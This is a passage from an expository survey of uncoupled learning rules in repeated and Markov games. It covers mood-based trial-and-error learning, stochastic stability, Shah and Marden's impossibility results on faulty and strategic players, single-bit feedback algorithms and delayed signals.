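Fu, Huang and colleagues closed this gap in *Satisfaction Paths in Markov Games* (2026). They replace each player with one virtual player for each state. A virtual player sets the probability of each action in its own state only, and its payoff is the real player's expected total discounted payoff when play starts in that state. A game with three players and four states therefore has twelve virtual players, four for each real player.

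The grouping is needed to return to the original game. If each virtual player had to stay whenever it was best responding, a real player could be stuck with part of a bad policy. Fu and colleagues instead require a group to stay only if all its members are best responding. This matches the original rule, because a policy is a best response exactly when no change in a single state can improve the total from that state. A real player who is dissatisfied in any state may therefore change the policy in every state.

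Fu and colleagues rely on the payoffs being analytic functions instead of polynomials, meaning that a power series describes them near every point. An analytic function can have infinitely many zeros, but if they accumulate at a point where it is defined, as they do here when λ approaches zero, the function must be zero along the whole line. This leads to the same contradiction at λ = 1. So every Markov game with finitely many players, states and actions has a finite satisficing path from any starting policies to an equilibrium.

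The policies must again be allowed to randomize. A game that never changes state is also a Markov game, so the 3 × 3 counterexample rules out the same guarantee for deterministic policies.

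## Content and discontent players who reach the highest total payoff without communicating

Players who stop searching only when they are best responding end up defecting in the single-round prisoner's dilemma. They can do better with a rule that ignores best responses and checks only whether their usual action still pays what it used to. A player using such a rule remembers three things:

- a baseline action, which the player normally repeats
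- a baseline payoff, which the player expects from that action
- a mood, which determines whether the player mostly repeats the baseline action (content) or searches (discontent).

The baseline payoff works as an aspiration level. The player keeps it unchanged until another payoff replaces it, whereas a moving threshold is an average. Rules of this kind are completely uncoupled.

### Moods that lead to an equilibrium

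*Learning by Trial and Error* (Young, 2008) introduced the idea with four moods. A content player repeats a baseline action but, with a small probability ε, tries another and adopts it only if it gives a higher payoff. If the payoff changes while the player repeats the baseline action, another player must have changed actions. The player then becomes hopeful after a rise or watchful after a fall, and repeats the same action for another round. If the rise lasts, the player becomes content again with a higher baseline payoff. If the fall lasts, the player becomes discontent, picks actions at random every round, and eventually settles on one.

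Because players wait an extra round before reacting, a single experiment does not move them away from a pure Nash equilibrium. The experimenter cannot raise its payoff, so it goes back to its baseline action, and the other players' payoffs return to normal. Players leave an equilibrium only if two experiments happen together or in close succession, which has a probability on the order of ε² per round. Away from equilibrium, some player can gain from a single experiment, so players leave with a probability on the order of ε. At ε = 0.01, an equilibrium therefore lasts roughly 10,000 rounds and other outcomes roughly 100.

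Young proved that if a game has a pure equilibrium and is interdependent (a condition explained below), the players can make the share of time they spend at pure equilibria as close to 1 as they like by experimenting rarely enough. As in regret testing, they never settle permanently. *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays* (Talebi, 2013) lists this as convergence "with frequency 1 − ε".

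Young's rule does not favour good equilibria over bad ones. Pradelski and Young (2010), in *Learning Efficient Nash Equilibria in Distributed Systems*, changed that by making discontent players more likely to settle when their current payoff is high. They illustrate the effect with this game.

| | Other player chooses A | Other player chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses A** | 40 | 30 |
| **Player chooses B** | 10 | 50 |

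Both players choosing A and both choosing B are equilibria. A is the safer choice with an unpredictable partner, earning 35 on average compared with 30 for B, and many learning processes lead both players to choose it. In Pradelski and Young's example, a discontent player accepts a payoff u with probability ε^(0.1 − 0.001u). Two discontent players who choose A both accept with probability ε^0.12, and two who choose B both accept with probability ε^0.10, which is higher when ε is small. Both equilibria take two experiments to leave, so as ε approaches zero, the higher chance of accepting B means the players spend almost all of their time there, where the total payoff is higher.

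With these numbers, the preference for B is very weak in practice. At ε = 0.001, two discontent players are only 15% more likely to accept 50 each than 40 each. For them to be ten times as likely, ε would have to be 10⁻⁵⁰.

Pradelski and Young's theorem shows that in any interdependent game with a pure equilibrium, the players favour the equilibria with the highest welfare. In games without one, they favour outcomes with high welfare and little to gain from deviating. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, the only pure equilibrium is mutual defection.

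### A rule with two moods

In *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning*, Marden, Young and Pao (2011) removed the preference for equilibria. One of their motivating examples is a wind farm, where each turbine slows the wind for those behind it. The farm may produce more in total if the front turbines take less energy from the wind. But the turbines cannot observe one another's settings, and engineers do not know exactly how one turbine's setting affects the rest.

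In their rule, players are either content or discontent, and payoffs are scaled to be at least 0 and below 1. The experimentation rate ε is a small positive number, and the constant c is at least as large as the number of players, n. Every round, each player does the following.

1. If content, repeat the baseline action with probability 1 − ε^c. Otherwise, pick one of the other actions at random.
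2. If discontent, pick any action at random, with equal probabilities.
3. Observe the payoff u.
4. If content, and both the action and the payoff match the baselines, change nothing.
5. In all other cases, take the action just played and the payoff u as the new baselines. Become content with probability ε^(1 − u), and discontent otherwise.

This is still a form of win-stay, lose-shift, but a win now means getting exactly the expected payoff, so any change, even a rise, counts as a disturbance. At ε = 0.001, a player whose payoff has just changed to 0.8 becomes or remains content with a probability of 25%. The probability is 3.2% for a payoff of 0.5 and 0.1% for a payoff of 0.

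### Why a high total payoff wins

The prisoner's dilemma with T = 0.8, R = 0.5, P = 0.2 and S = 0 shows how the rule works. Suppose both players are discontent. They choose at random, so each of the four outcomes comes up in a quarter of rounds. Because they decide separately whether to accept their payoffs, the chance that both accept is the product

ε^(1 − u₁) × ε^(1 − u₂) = ε^(2 − (u₁ + u₂)).

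Multiplying the players' probabilities adds the exponents, so the joint probability depends only on the sum of the payoffs, and neither player has to know what the other earned.

| Outcome | Payoffs | Total | Chance that both accept | At ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.0 | ε^1.0 | 1 in 1,000 |
| One defects | 0.8 and 0 | 0.8 | ε^1.2 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Both defect | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.4 | ε^1.6 | 1 in 63,000 |

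A successful defector accepts readily, but the exploited partner almost never does. While the partner keeps searching, the defector's payoff keeps changing, so the defector becomes discontent too. The players can also settle one after the other, but when ε is small, this possibility multiplies all the chances in the table by about the same factor.

Once both players are content, they repeat their actions until one of them experiments. Experiments are equally rare at all four outcomes, and a single one changes both players' payoffs and usually leaves both discontent. Each outcome therefore lasts about equally long once reached, even though mutual defection is an equilibrium, and the players spend the most time at the outcome they reach most often.

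The rule maximizes the total payoff regardless of how the players share it. If T + S were greater than 2R, it would favour outcomes in which one player exploits the other.

### Stochastic stability and interdependence

In larger games, players can move between outcomes in so many ways that calculating the exact share of time they spend at each is impractical. Marden and colleagues instead look for the stochastically stable states, which are those where the players' share of time does not shrink to zero as ε approaches zero.

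The method compares the exponents of ε in the transition probabilities. A transition whose probability shrinks in proportion to ε^r has resistance r, and the resistance of a route is the sum of the resistances of its transitions. A state is settled if everyone is content and the baseline actions produce the baseline payoffs. W denotes the welfare of a settled state.

- Going from a settled state to general discontent has resistance c, because one experiment is enough.
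- Going from general discontent to a settled state has resistance n − W, because every player has to accept a payoff.
- Going directly from one settled state to another has a resistance of at least c, because it also takes an experiment.

To compare states, pick one as the destination. From every other state, draw one transition so that all routes eventually lead to the destination, and add up the resistances. The stochastically stable states are the destinations with the lowest possible sum. With m settled states, the cheapest arrangement for any one of them leads every other settled state to general discontent and then goes from there to the destination. Its sum is

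c(m − 1) + n − W.

The sums for settled states differ only in the welfare W, so the state with the highest W has the lowest sum. In the prisoner's dilemma with c = 2, the sums are 7.0 for mutual cooperation, 7.2 for each one-sided defection and 7.6 for mutual defection. General discontent has a sum of 8, because all four settled states must lead to it. If c were 0.5, the sums would be 2.5 for mutual cooperation and 2 for general discontent, so the players would spend most of their time searching. Experiments therefore have to be rare enough for the players to recover from one before the next.

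This argument assumes that one experiment can make everyone discontent. That is possible if the game is interdependent, meaning that whatever the players are currently doing, any group that leaves somebody out can change at least one outsider's payoff by changing its own actions. Discontent can then spread from player to player until it reaches everyone.

To see why the condition matters, suppose player 1 earns 0.6 from A and 0.5 from B whatever player 2 does. Player 2 earns nothing if player 1 chooses A and 0.9 if player 1 chooses B. The total is higher with B, but player 2 cannot make player 1 discontent, so player 1 spends most of the time on A if ε is small enough.

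Games with randomly drawn payoffs are interdependent because no two payoffs are exactly equal. Games with ties can still be interdependent. In Pradelski and Young's example, commuters usually don't affect drivers on other routes, but they could slow those drivers down by switching to their routes.

Marden and colleagues proved that in every finite interdependent game, a state is stochastically stable exactly when everyone is content, the baseline payoffs match the baseline actions, and those actions have the highest welfare. The best outcome does not have to be an equilibrium. Unlike cooperation between two WSLS players who could gain from defecting, cooperation here does not depend on the threat of punishment. A player whose partner defects just starts to search, without knowing that anyone has defected.

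### Why small ε means slow learning

The theorem describes behavior in the limit, but players who use an actual value of ε have to compromise. The table below gives approximate figures for the prisoner's dilemma above, calculated from the rule's probabilities with c = 2.

| ε | Time spent in mutual cooperation | Average wait for an experiment once both are content |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 51% | 5,000 rounds |
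| 0.001 | 67% | 500,000 rounds |
| 0.000001 | 89% | 500 billion rounds |

If the players first settle on a bad outcome, they stay there until somebody experiments. At one round per second, the wait in the last row is about 16,000 years. Two WSLS players would need at most three rounds, but only with a threshold that suits this game. Players with moods can use the same rule in any interdependent game, but they can take far longer.

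Larger groups are even slower because c must be at least n. With ε = 0.1 and c = 10, ten players together experiment once every billion rounds on average. To choose c, each player also needs to know an upper limit on the number of players, which is awkward for a rule meant for players who know nothing about the others.

Pradelski and Young acknowledge the same difficulty with their own rule. They cite results showing that the time uncoupled learning takes to reach an equilibrium, or an efficient outcome, can grow exponentially with the size of the game. They leave open whether moderate values of ε might get players close to equilibrium quickly in some kinds of games. *Performance Analysis of Trial and Error Algorithms* (2017) states that the convergence rates of both rules are an open question and that the full set of transition probabilities is too large to compute. It uses simplified models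 to estimate how soon players reach the desired state and how long they stay there.

*Distributed Power Allocation with SINR Constraints Using Trial and Error Learning* (2012) applies Young's rule to transmitters choosing their power levels. It finds that a larger ε reduces the share of time spent at equilibrium and so harms the network's performance.

In *Improved Trial and Error Learning for Random Games*, Taupin, Leturc and Le Martret (2025) modify the two-mood rule, under which a content player can become discontent after an improvement and players keep experimenting even when they already have the highest possible payoff. In their version, a content player stays content when other players' actions raise its payoff, and a player with the maximum payoff of 1 does not experiment. If some outcome gives everyone 1, it is absorbing, and the players reach such an outcome with probability one.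 This helps in problems such as channel choice, where everybody can succeed at once, but not in the prisoner's dilemma, where no outcome gives both players their maximum.

Payoffs that vary at random are a more basic problem, because a content player treats any change in payoff as a disturbance. *Distributed Learning in the Presence of Disturbances* (2016) extends the theorem to interdependent games in which independent random disturbances affect the payoffs. The baseline payoffs in its stochastically stable states are those the players earn under a "maximising disturbance", which may differ from their average payoffs. Taupin and colleagues aim for the highest average welfare. Their players hold each action for a fixed number of rounds, average the payoffs and round the result to a coarse scale. The players ignore changes of a single step on that scale, so small errors in the averages don't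 make them discontent. A finer scale requires longer averaging, which slows learning further. Taupin and colleagues also show that if payoffs don't vary at random, players who lower ε slowly enough during play get a stronger form of convergence.

### One player who acts at random or never changes

All these results assume that every player follows the rule. Shah and Marden (2026), in *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, ask what happens when one player does not. They consider two simple kinds of faulty player, one who acts at random every round and one who always plays the same action.

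If one player acts at random, everyone else is discontent in every stochastically stable state. Because the game is interdependent, the random actions keep changing somebody's payoff, and that player's search makes the others discontent too. A discontent player occasionally accepts a payoff but soon loses it, and the chance of accepting one shrinks with ε. All action profiles therefore occur equally often in the long run. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the average payoff per player is then 0.375 instead of 0.5.

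A player who always cooperates does less damage to the total but earns 0 when the other player defects. The other player gets 0.5 for cooperating and 0.8 for defecting, so the rule leads them to defect, about 87% of the time at ε = 0.001 and c = 2, even though the best outcome requires both to cooperate. The rule balances the players' interests only through their moods, so a player who never becomes discontent has no influence on the result. A player who always defects doesn't gain much either, because the other player does best by defecting too, and both then earn 0.2.

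Shah and Marden show with a three-player game that the players who follow the rule can fail to maximize even their own combined payoff, given what the faulty player does. When player 3 always plays B, players 1 and 2 have these payoffs, with player 1's first.

| | Player 2 plays A | Player 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays A** | 0 and 0.1 | 0 and 0.9 |
| **Player 1 plays B** | 0.1 and 0 | 0.1 and 0.1 |

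The best combined payoff is 0.9, which requires player 1 to choose A. But player 1 earns 0 from A and 0.1 from B whatever player 2 does. The full game is interdependent because player 3 could change player 1's payoff by playing A. With player 3 fixed, player 2 cannot make player 1 discontent, and in the only stochastically stable outcome both players choose B, for a combined payoff of 0.2.

No other completely uncoupled rule can solve this problem in every interdependent game. To prove this, Shah and Marden change the game so that player 2 earns 0 instead of 0.9 when player 1 plays A and the others play B. Player 1 should choose A in the original game and B in the altered one. But while player 3 plays B, player 1 gets 0 from A and 0.1 from B in both games, so any rule that uses only player 1's own actions and payoffs must behave the same way in both and get at least one of them wrong.

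This limit comes from a lack of information, so more memory or patience would not help. Player 2 could tell the two games apart but cannot convey this through player 1's payoffs.

### A player who wants more

A self-interested player can exploit Marden and colleagues' rule by being harder to please. Shah and Marden add a parameter b, between 0 and 1, so that a player becomes content with probability ε^(b(1 − u)). The original rule has b = 1, and the theorem still holds if everyone uses the same b. If one player uses a different value, the group maximizes a weighted sum of payoffs, in which that player's weight is their b divided by the b everyone else uses.

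Suppose player 2 uses b = 1/2 in the prisoner's dilemma and player 1 switches from 1/2 to 1. Player 1's payoff then counts twice as much as player 2's. Mutual cooperation scores 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.5, while player 1 defecting while player 2 cooperates scores 0 + 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. The only stochastically stable outcome is therefore the one in which player 1 exploits player 2. The higher b makes player 1 less willing to accept any payoff, especially a low one, so player 2 ends up accepting an outcome that player 1 will tolerate.

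If player 2 also raises b to 1, the ratio returns to 1 and the players go back to mutual cooperation. A group that starts at b = 1 is safe from this trick because b cannot exceed 1.

Shah and Marden then give player 1 a different learning rule, which works even if player 2 uses b = 1. A content player 1 never experiments but sometimes becomes discontent spontaneously, with a much higher probability when the payoff is low. With the functions in their example and ε = 0.001, player 1 abandons mutual cooperation after about five rounds on average, but keeps exploiting a cooperator for around 24,000 rounds. Player 2 can reach a lasting outcome only by accepting a payoff of 0. In any interdependent game, every stochastically stable outcome under this rule gives the deviating player their highest payoff. To set up the rule, that player has to know their highest payoff, a lower bound on the gaps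 between their possible payoffs, and the number of players.

### What the impossibility theorem covers

Their last theorem states that no completely uncoupled rule can have both of the following properties:

- whenever everyone follows the rule in a finite interdependent game, play leads only to outcomes with the highest welfare
- in none of these games can a player raise their long-run payoff by switching alone to another completely uncoupled rule.

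The proof uses a player who follows the rule but applies it to false payoffs. Suppose player 1 in the prisoner's dilemma replaces the payoffs 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 with 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.9 before applying the rule. The payoffs stay in the same order, but all of them except the payoff for defecting against a cooperator are now close to zero.

| Outcome | Real total | Total with player 1's false payoffs |
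|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1.0 | 0.52 |
| Only player 1 defects | 0.8 | 0.90 |
| Only player 2 defects | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Both defect | 0.4 | 0.21 |

Play proceeds exactly as if these payoffs were real, because the rule uses no other information. The rule maximizes welfare in the game with these payoffs, so player 1 ends up defecting and player 2 cooperating. Player 1's real payoff is then 0.8, compared with 0.5 for following the rule honestly.

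The theorem shows that every such rule fails in the same prisoner's dilemma, whatever the rule's moods, memory or speed. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma after player 1 distorts the payoffs, so the rules would fail even if they only had to work in prisoner's dilemmas. However, the proof requires exploitation to yield a higher total payoff than mutual cooperation in the distorted game, so it would not apply to rules that have to maximize welfare only in dilemmas where mutual cooperation gives the highest total payoff.

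In some games, a player gains nothing by deviating. If one outcome gives everyone their highest payoff, as when both players choose B in Pradelski and Young's example, a rule that maximizes welfare already leads there, so nobody can gain by deviating. The theorem also covers only one deviating player. If both players in the prisoner's dilemma distort their payoffs in the same way, each one-sided defection scores 0.9 and mutual cooperation only 0.04. By symmetry, each player is then the exploiter half the time and the victim half the time in the long run. The choice of learning rule is therefore itself a prisoner's dilemma, since each player averages 0.4 instead of the 0.5 they would get if both were honest.

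Engineers who program every turbine in a wind farm can rule out self-interest, so the results on faulty players are more worrying for them. A turbine stuck at one setting is an ordinary failure, and the others cannot detect it from their own power output. But the results show only that no single rule copes with such a fault in every interdependent game, so a rule designed for a particular kind of wind farm might still work.

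Rules fitted to a known game can also avoid being exploited. Ordinary WSLS with an aspiration level between 0.2 and 0.5 leads two players to mutual cooperation in this prisoner's dilemma, and because T + P = 2R, no strategy earns more against it in the long run than cooperating. The theorem does not apply to WSLS, because WSLS fails to maximize welfare in many other games. Shah and Marden suggest that letting players communicate or coordinate may prevent exploitation of rules meant to work in all interdependent games, since players who see only their own payoffs cannot detect that someone is deviating.

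## One broadcast bit per player per round

Under the mood-based rule, a discontent player can unsettle the others only by changing their payoffs. Menon and Baras (2013), in *A Distributed Learning Algorithm with Bit-valued Communications for Multi-agent Welfare Optimization*, add a second way to do this, a one-bit message with which players tell one another whether they are content. Players never exchange payoff figures or learn the total payoff.

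The message matters most in games that are not interdependent. In the earlier example, player 1 prefers A because it pays 0.6 instead of 0.5, although B would raise player 2's payoff from 0 to 0.9. Without messages, the total payoff is therefore 0.6 most of the time, although B would give 1.4. If player 2 can report its discontent, player 1 has a reason to search again even though its own payoff hasn't changed.

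Menon and Baras therefore replace interdependence with a condition on a network. The network has an arrow from one player to another if the first can change the second's payoff or send it a bit. In a 2016 paper, *Distributed Learning Algorithm for Multi agent Welfare Optimization*, they call the arrows based on payoffs implicit communication. The network has to be connected so that discontent can spread from any player to any other. In the example, player 1 reaches player 2 through payoffs, and player 2 reaches player 1 through messages. An engineer thus needs to add communication links only where payoffs alone don't connect the players.

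If the network meets this condition and the players lower their exploration rate on a suitable schedule, they converge to the highest welfare. Menon and Baras had used such a schedule in *Convergence Guarantees for a Decentralized Algorithm Achieving Pareto Optimality* (2013) for the original rule, which has no messages. Both guarantees hold only in the limit and don't bound how long the players take to find the best outcome.

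### Random play, a random bit and a counter

*Achieving Pareto Optimality in Games via Single-bit Feedback* (Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin, 2025) uses the bit differently and does get a bound on the time. Its players have no moods that carry over between rounds. They explore for the first K rounds of an H-round game and then commit. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and ε is again a small positive number. In each exploration round, every player does the following.

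1. Pick an action at random, with equal probabilities.
2. Observe the payoff u.
3. Broadcast 1 (content) with probability ε^(1 − u), and 0 (discontent) otherwise.
4. If every player broadcast 1, add one to a counter for the action just played.

After K rounds, each player picks the action with the highest count and plays it in all the remaining rounds.

The algorithm keeps the satisfaction signal of win-stay, lose-shift, but the bits affect only the counters, and players do not shift in response to a loss. During exploration, players choose actions at random regardless of their results. After that, each player keeps one action whatever it earns.

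Step 3 is random because a single bit holds so little information. With a fixed threshold of 0.4, a player would send the same bit for payoffs of 0.5 and 0.9. With a random bit, the player broadcasts 1 more often after higher payoffs. At ε = 0.06, a player broadcasts 1 after 57% of payoffs of 0.8, 24% of payoffs of 0.5 and 6% of payoffs of 0.

### Why unanimous rounds point to high welfare

As with acceptances under the mood-based rule, the chance that all n players broadcast 1 is the product of their separate chances:

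ε^(1 − u₁) × … × ε^(1 − uₙ) = ε^(n − W),

where W is the welfare of the actions they have just played. Because the players explore uniformly, every combination of actions comes up equally often. Among the rounds in which everyone is content, each combination therefore appears in proportion to ε^(n − W), and the one with the highest welfare appears most.

Suppose two players have two actions each, with total payoffs of 1.6, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.4, and ε is 0.06.

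| Actions | Welfare | Chance that both broadcast 1 | At ε = 0.06 | Share of all-content rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | 1.6 | ε^0.4 | 32.5% | 75.5% |
| A and B | 1.0 | ε^1.0 | 6.0% | 14.0% |
| B and A | 0.8 | ε^1.2 | 3.4% | 8.0% |
| B and B | 0.4 | ε^1.6 | 1.1% | 2.6% |

Both players are content in about 11% of exploration rounds. Neither could draw up this table, because neither sees the other's action, but each can count its own actions in these rounds. Player 1 played A in 89% of them and player 2 in 83%, so both commit to A.

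Every player hears every bit, so the game does not have to be interdependent. The best outcome does not have to be an equilibrium either. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, each player cooperates in about 68% of the rounds when both are content, and around 2,400 exploration rounds are enough for both to commit to cooperation with 99% certainty. Under the mood-based rule with ε = 0.001, the same two players wait about 500,000 rounds for a single experiment.

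### How small ε has to be

A player that counts only its own actions can choose the wrong one when several slightly worse outcomes share an action. Suppose the total payoff is 1.5 whenever player 1 plays B. If player 1 plays A, the total is 1.6 when player 2 plays A and 0 when player 2 plays B. The best pair of actions is the most common one in all-content rounds, but player 1's count for B combines two pairs that are almost as good. Player 1 therefore tends to commit to B unless ε is below about 0.001. At ε = 0.06, exploring for longer would only make player 1 more likely to commit to B.

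Kiremitci and colleagues rule this out with a condition on ε. Let M be the number of combinations of actions, W* the highest welfare and W₂ the second highest. For some positive number δ (which has nothing to do with discounting here), they require

ε < (M + δ)^(−1/(W* − W₂)).

The best combination then makes up more than half of the rounds in which every player is content, so each player's action in that combination is the one they play most often in those rounds. In the example with total welfare of 1.6 and 1.0, δ = 1 gives a limit of 0.068, so 0.06 is just small enough. With totals of 1.6 and 1.5, the limit is one in ten million.

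### What the regret bound promises

Regret is the total welfare lost compared with playing the best joint action throughout. The algorithm loses welfare during exploration, and it loses more if the players commit to the wrong actions. If K stayed fixed as the game got longer, so would the chance of a wrong commitment, and the expected loss from it would grow in proportion to H. K therefore has to grow with H, but only slowly, because each additional exploration round reduces the chance of error by a constant factor.

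The proof compares the frequency of each all-content combination with its true probability. The players are sure to commit correctly if every frequency is within a margin z of the truth, where

z = δ ε^(n − W₂) / M².

By a standard inequality due to Hoeffding, a single frequency is off by z or more with probability at most 2 exp(−2Kz²). Adding this up over all M combinations leads to the exploration length

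K = log(4MHz²) / (2z²).

With this K, the chance of a wrong commitment is at most 1/(2Hz²). A wrong commitment can affect at most H rounds, so this risk adds at most a constant to the expected regret. The rest of the regret comes from exploration and grows as log H.

In the worked example, M is 4 and W₂ is 1.0, so with δ = 1 the margin z is 0.06/16 = 0.00375. For a game of a million rounds, the formula gives

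K = log(225) / 0.000028125 ≈ 193,000.

The two players would choose at random for almost a fifth of the game to decide among only four possibilities. While exploring, they would lose 0.65 per round on average, or about 125,000 in total, compared with 650,000 if they explored for the whole game.

K grows slowly as the game gets longer. For a trillion rounds, it rises only to about 684,000, a negligible share of the game. K is large mainly because the logarithm is multiplied by 1/(2z²), which is about 35,600 here. Describing regret as "logarithmic" leaves out such constants.

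Much of this constant comes from the proof method. Calculating the error probability directly from the rates at which the two actions collect endorsements shows that 500 exploration rounds are enough to bring the chance of a wrong commitment below one in a million. The loss from exploration would then be about 325 instead of 125,000. But the players can't do this calculation without knowing the payoffs, and even the official formula requires W₂ and the gap between the two best totals. The players initially know neither, so someone has to guess K and ε for them.

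### More players

The constant grows steeply with the number of players. The next table extends the worked example. Each player has two actions, the best combination gives each player 0.8, the second-best total is 0.6 below the best total, δ is 1, and ε is at its upper limit.

| Players | Combinations of actions | Limit on ε | Average wait for one endorsement of the best combination | Constant in front of the logarithm |
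|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.068 | 12 rounds | 27,000 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.026 | 72 rounds | 13 million |
| 5 | 32 | 0.0029 | 11,000 rounds | 7 × 10¹³ |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.0000096 | 10¹³ rounds | 7 × 10³⁷ |

More players means more combinations, which requires a smaller ε, and a smaller ε makes it rarer for everyone to be content at once. The average waits do not depend on Hoeffding's inequality, so a sharper proof could not remove them at these values of ε. However, the limit on ε is sufficient but not necessary, so a larger value might work in many games.

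Better scaling can also shorten the wait a great deal. The 1 in ε^(1 − u) only keeps the probability from exceeding 1. Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin (2026), in *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback*, let each player replace that 1 with any number at least as large as the player's highest possible payoff. If nobody in the ten-player example can earn more than 0.8, the players can use 0.8 − u, and they will all broadcast 1 whenever they play the best combination. The average wait falls from ten trillion rounds to 1,024. Each combination's share of the all-content rounds stays the same, because every combination's chance rises by the same factor. Rescaling helps less when the players' interests conflict. Two cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma each earn 0.3 less than their highest possible payoff, and that difference stays in the exponent.

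Sending one bit per player per round requires little communication, but it does not shorten the search. Ten players choosing at random between two actions need 1,024 rounds on average to try one particular combination, and every additional player with two actions doubles the wait. If the ten players have to send their bits to each of the others separately, they send 90 bits in total per exploration round, and none once they have committed.

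In *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning Over Dynamic Networks*, Kiremitci and Sayin (2026) simulated the scheme on a game with seven players, three actions each and randomly drawn payoffs, which has 2,187 combinations of actions. When every player could hear every other, average welfare over 50 runs rose quickly and levelled off near the optimum within a million exploration rounds. They did not run the mood-based rule for comparison because, they said, a randomly drawn game may not meet its conditions. But random payoffs almost never tie, so such a game is almost certainly interdependent, and the comparison would have helped to show how much the broadcast bit helps.

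### When several outcomes are equally good

Kiremitci and colleagues' guarantee requires a single best combination, though they describe it as covering arbitrary finite games. If two combinations tie for the highest welfare, W* − W₂ is zero and no ε satisfies the condition.

Ties are sometimes harmless. The two drivers are equally well off if both keep left or both keep right, so the two outcomes are endorsed about equally often. But each endorsement raises both drivers' counters at the same time, so if left happens to be endorsed more often, both drivers commit to left.

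When three outcomes are equally good, the players' counters can lead them to a combination that isn't one of the three. Suppose the best combinations are (A, A), (A, B) and (B, C), with player 1's action first. Player 1 gets endorsements for A from two of them and almost certainly commits to A. Player 2 gets about the same number of endorsements for A, B and C, and one time in three C will be slightly ahead. The players then commit to (A, C), which may be the worst outcome in the game, and never leave it. Kiremitci and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper that players who could see each other's actions would avoid this by counting combinations.

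Exact ties are unlikely when payoffs come from measurements. Near-ties are more common, and they are a problem because they push the limit on ε towards zero. But they also matter less, because players who settle for the second-best total lose little in each round.

### Faulty players and missing bits

The single-bit algorithm supports Shah and Marden's suggestion that communication can make a rule more robust, at least against players who are merely faulty.

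A player who acts at random does no harm during exploration, when everyone else does too. If one player in the prisoner's dilemma keeps choosing at random after the other has committed to cooperation, the average payoff across the two is 0.45, compared with 0.375 under the mood-based rule, but the random player gets 0.65 and the cooperator only 0.25.

The bit also solves the three-player game that no completely uncoupled rule could handle along with its altered version. In the original game, player 3 is stuck on B, and player 1 cannot tell from its own payoffs that it should accept 0 so that player 2 can earn 0.9. But player 2 broadcasts 1 much more often after earning 0.9. If player 3 always broadcasts 1 and ε = 0.06, player 1's counter for A grows about 4.5 times as fast as its counter for B. In the altered game, where player 2 earns 0 instead of 0.9, the counter for B grows faster.

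A broken transmitter does more damage than a stuck action. If one player's bit is always 0, no round is all-content, every counter stays at zero, and the other players learn nothing however much they explore. Kiremitci and Sayin acknowledge that the scheme relies on every player reliably receiving every other player's bit, and they adapt it to networks in which links fail.

### Why the bits have to be honest

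A self-interested player can still manipulate the result, most simply by exploring honestly and then ignoring the commitment. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects after both counters have settled on cooperation earns 0.8 instead of 0.5 in every remaining round. The partner earns 0 and keeps cooperating, because the algorithm does not respond to losses. Two WSLS players, by contrast, would change their moves after a defection.

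A player can also change what the group commits to by using a smaller private ε, which makes that player harder to satisfy. Suppose player 2 uses an ε of 0.06 and player 1 uses its square, 0.0036. Squaring ε doubles the exponent, so player 1's payoff counts twice in the welfare that the group maximizes. In Kiremitci and colleagues' general formula, each player's weight is proportional to the logarithm of that player's ε. With these weights, welfare is again higher when player 1 defects and player 2 cooperates than when both cooperate. Player 1's counter therefore favours D and player 2's favours C, and each player commits to the favoured action.

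A higher b has the same effect under the mood-based rule, but b has an upper limit, whereas a player can make a private ε as small as they like. At the extreme, player 1 broadcasts 1 only after earning 0.8. All-content rounds then make up 1.5% of exploration, and in all of them player 1 defects and player 2 cooperates. If both players broadcast this way, they are never content in the same round, so neither learns anything.

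Shah and Marden's impossibility theorem covers only completely uncoupled rules, so it does not formally apply here, but the main step of its proof still works. A player who feeds false payoffs into the algorithm broadcasts exactly the same bits as an honest player with those payoffs, so the group maximizes welfare as if the false payoffs were real. Communication therefore protects the group against some faults, but not against a player who uses false payoffs for personal gain.

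Player 2 also cannot detect the cheating from the broadcast bits. During exploration of the prisoner's dilemma, an honest player broadcasts a 1 in about 24% of rounds, and a player who uses the squared ε does so in about 10%. Player 2 can measure the lower rate but cannot attribute it to cheating, because an honest player with lower payoffs could broadcast a 1 just as rarely. Menon and Baras avoid the problem in their 2016 paper by assuming that the agents are "non-strategic", which is reasonable for turbines under one owner but not for companies with competing interests.

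## Delayed rewards and delayed signals

So far, players have learned the result of each round before choosing their next move. A made-up example shows what can go wrong when results come late. Action A always wins and action B always loses, but each signal arrives one round late. The player doesn't know about the delay, so they keep or change their current action based on the result of the previous one.

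| Round | Action | Signal after the round | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | None yet | Tries B |
| 2 | B | Win, from A in round 1 | Stays with B |
| 3 | B | Loss, from B in round 2 | Shifts to A |
| 4 | A | Loss, from B in round 3 | Shifts to B |
| 5 | B | Win, from A in round 4 | Stays with B |

Unless the player opens with A twice, they repeat B, B, A forever and win a third of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. With a delay of two rounds, the player wins three rounds in seven unless they open with A three times.

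Delay also reduces rewards when results are noisy. In Robbins's two-coin problem, a one-round delay lowers the share of heads under WSLS from 70% to 62.5%, only slightly above the 60% from picking a coin at random.

A player who knows the exact delay can match each signal to the action that caused it. If the player knows only an upper limit on the delay, they can hold each action for more rounds than that limit and judge it by the last signal. In the example, a player who starts with B and holds each action for two rounds loses twice, switches to A and stays there.

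Holding an action for several rounds also lets the player average the signals. Suppose the player with the two coins holds each one for 11 tosses, ignores the first signal (which is about the previous coin) and stays if at least six of the other ten were heads. The player then gets heads about 78% of the time, which is more than ordinary WSLS gets when there is no delay. However, the player reacts more slowly if the coins change.

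### Actions whose value appears later

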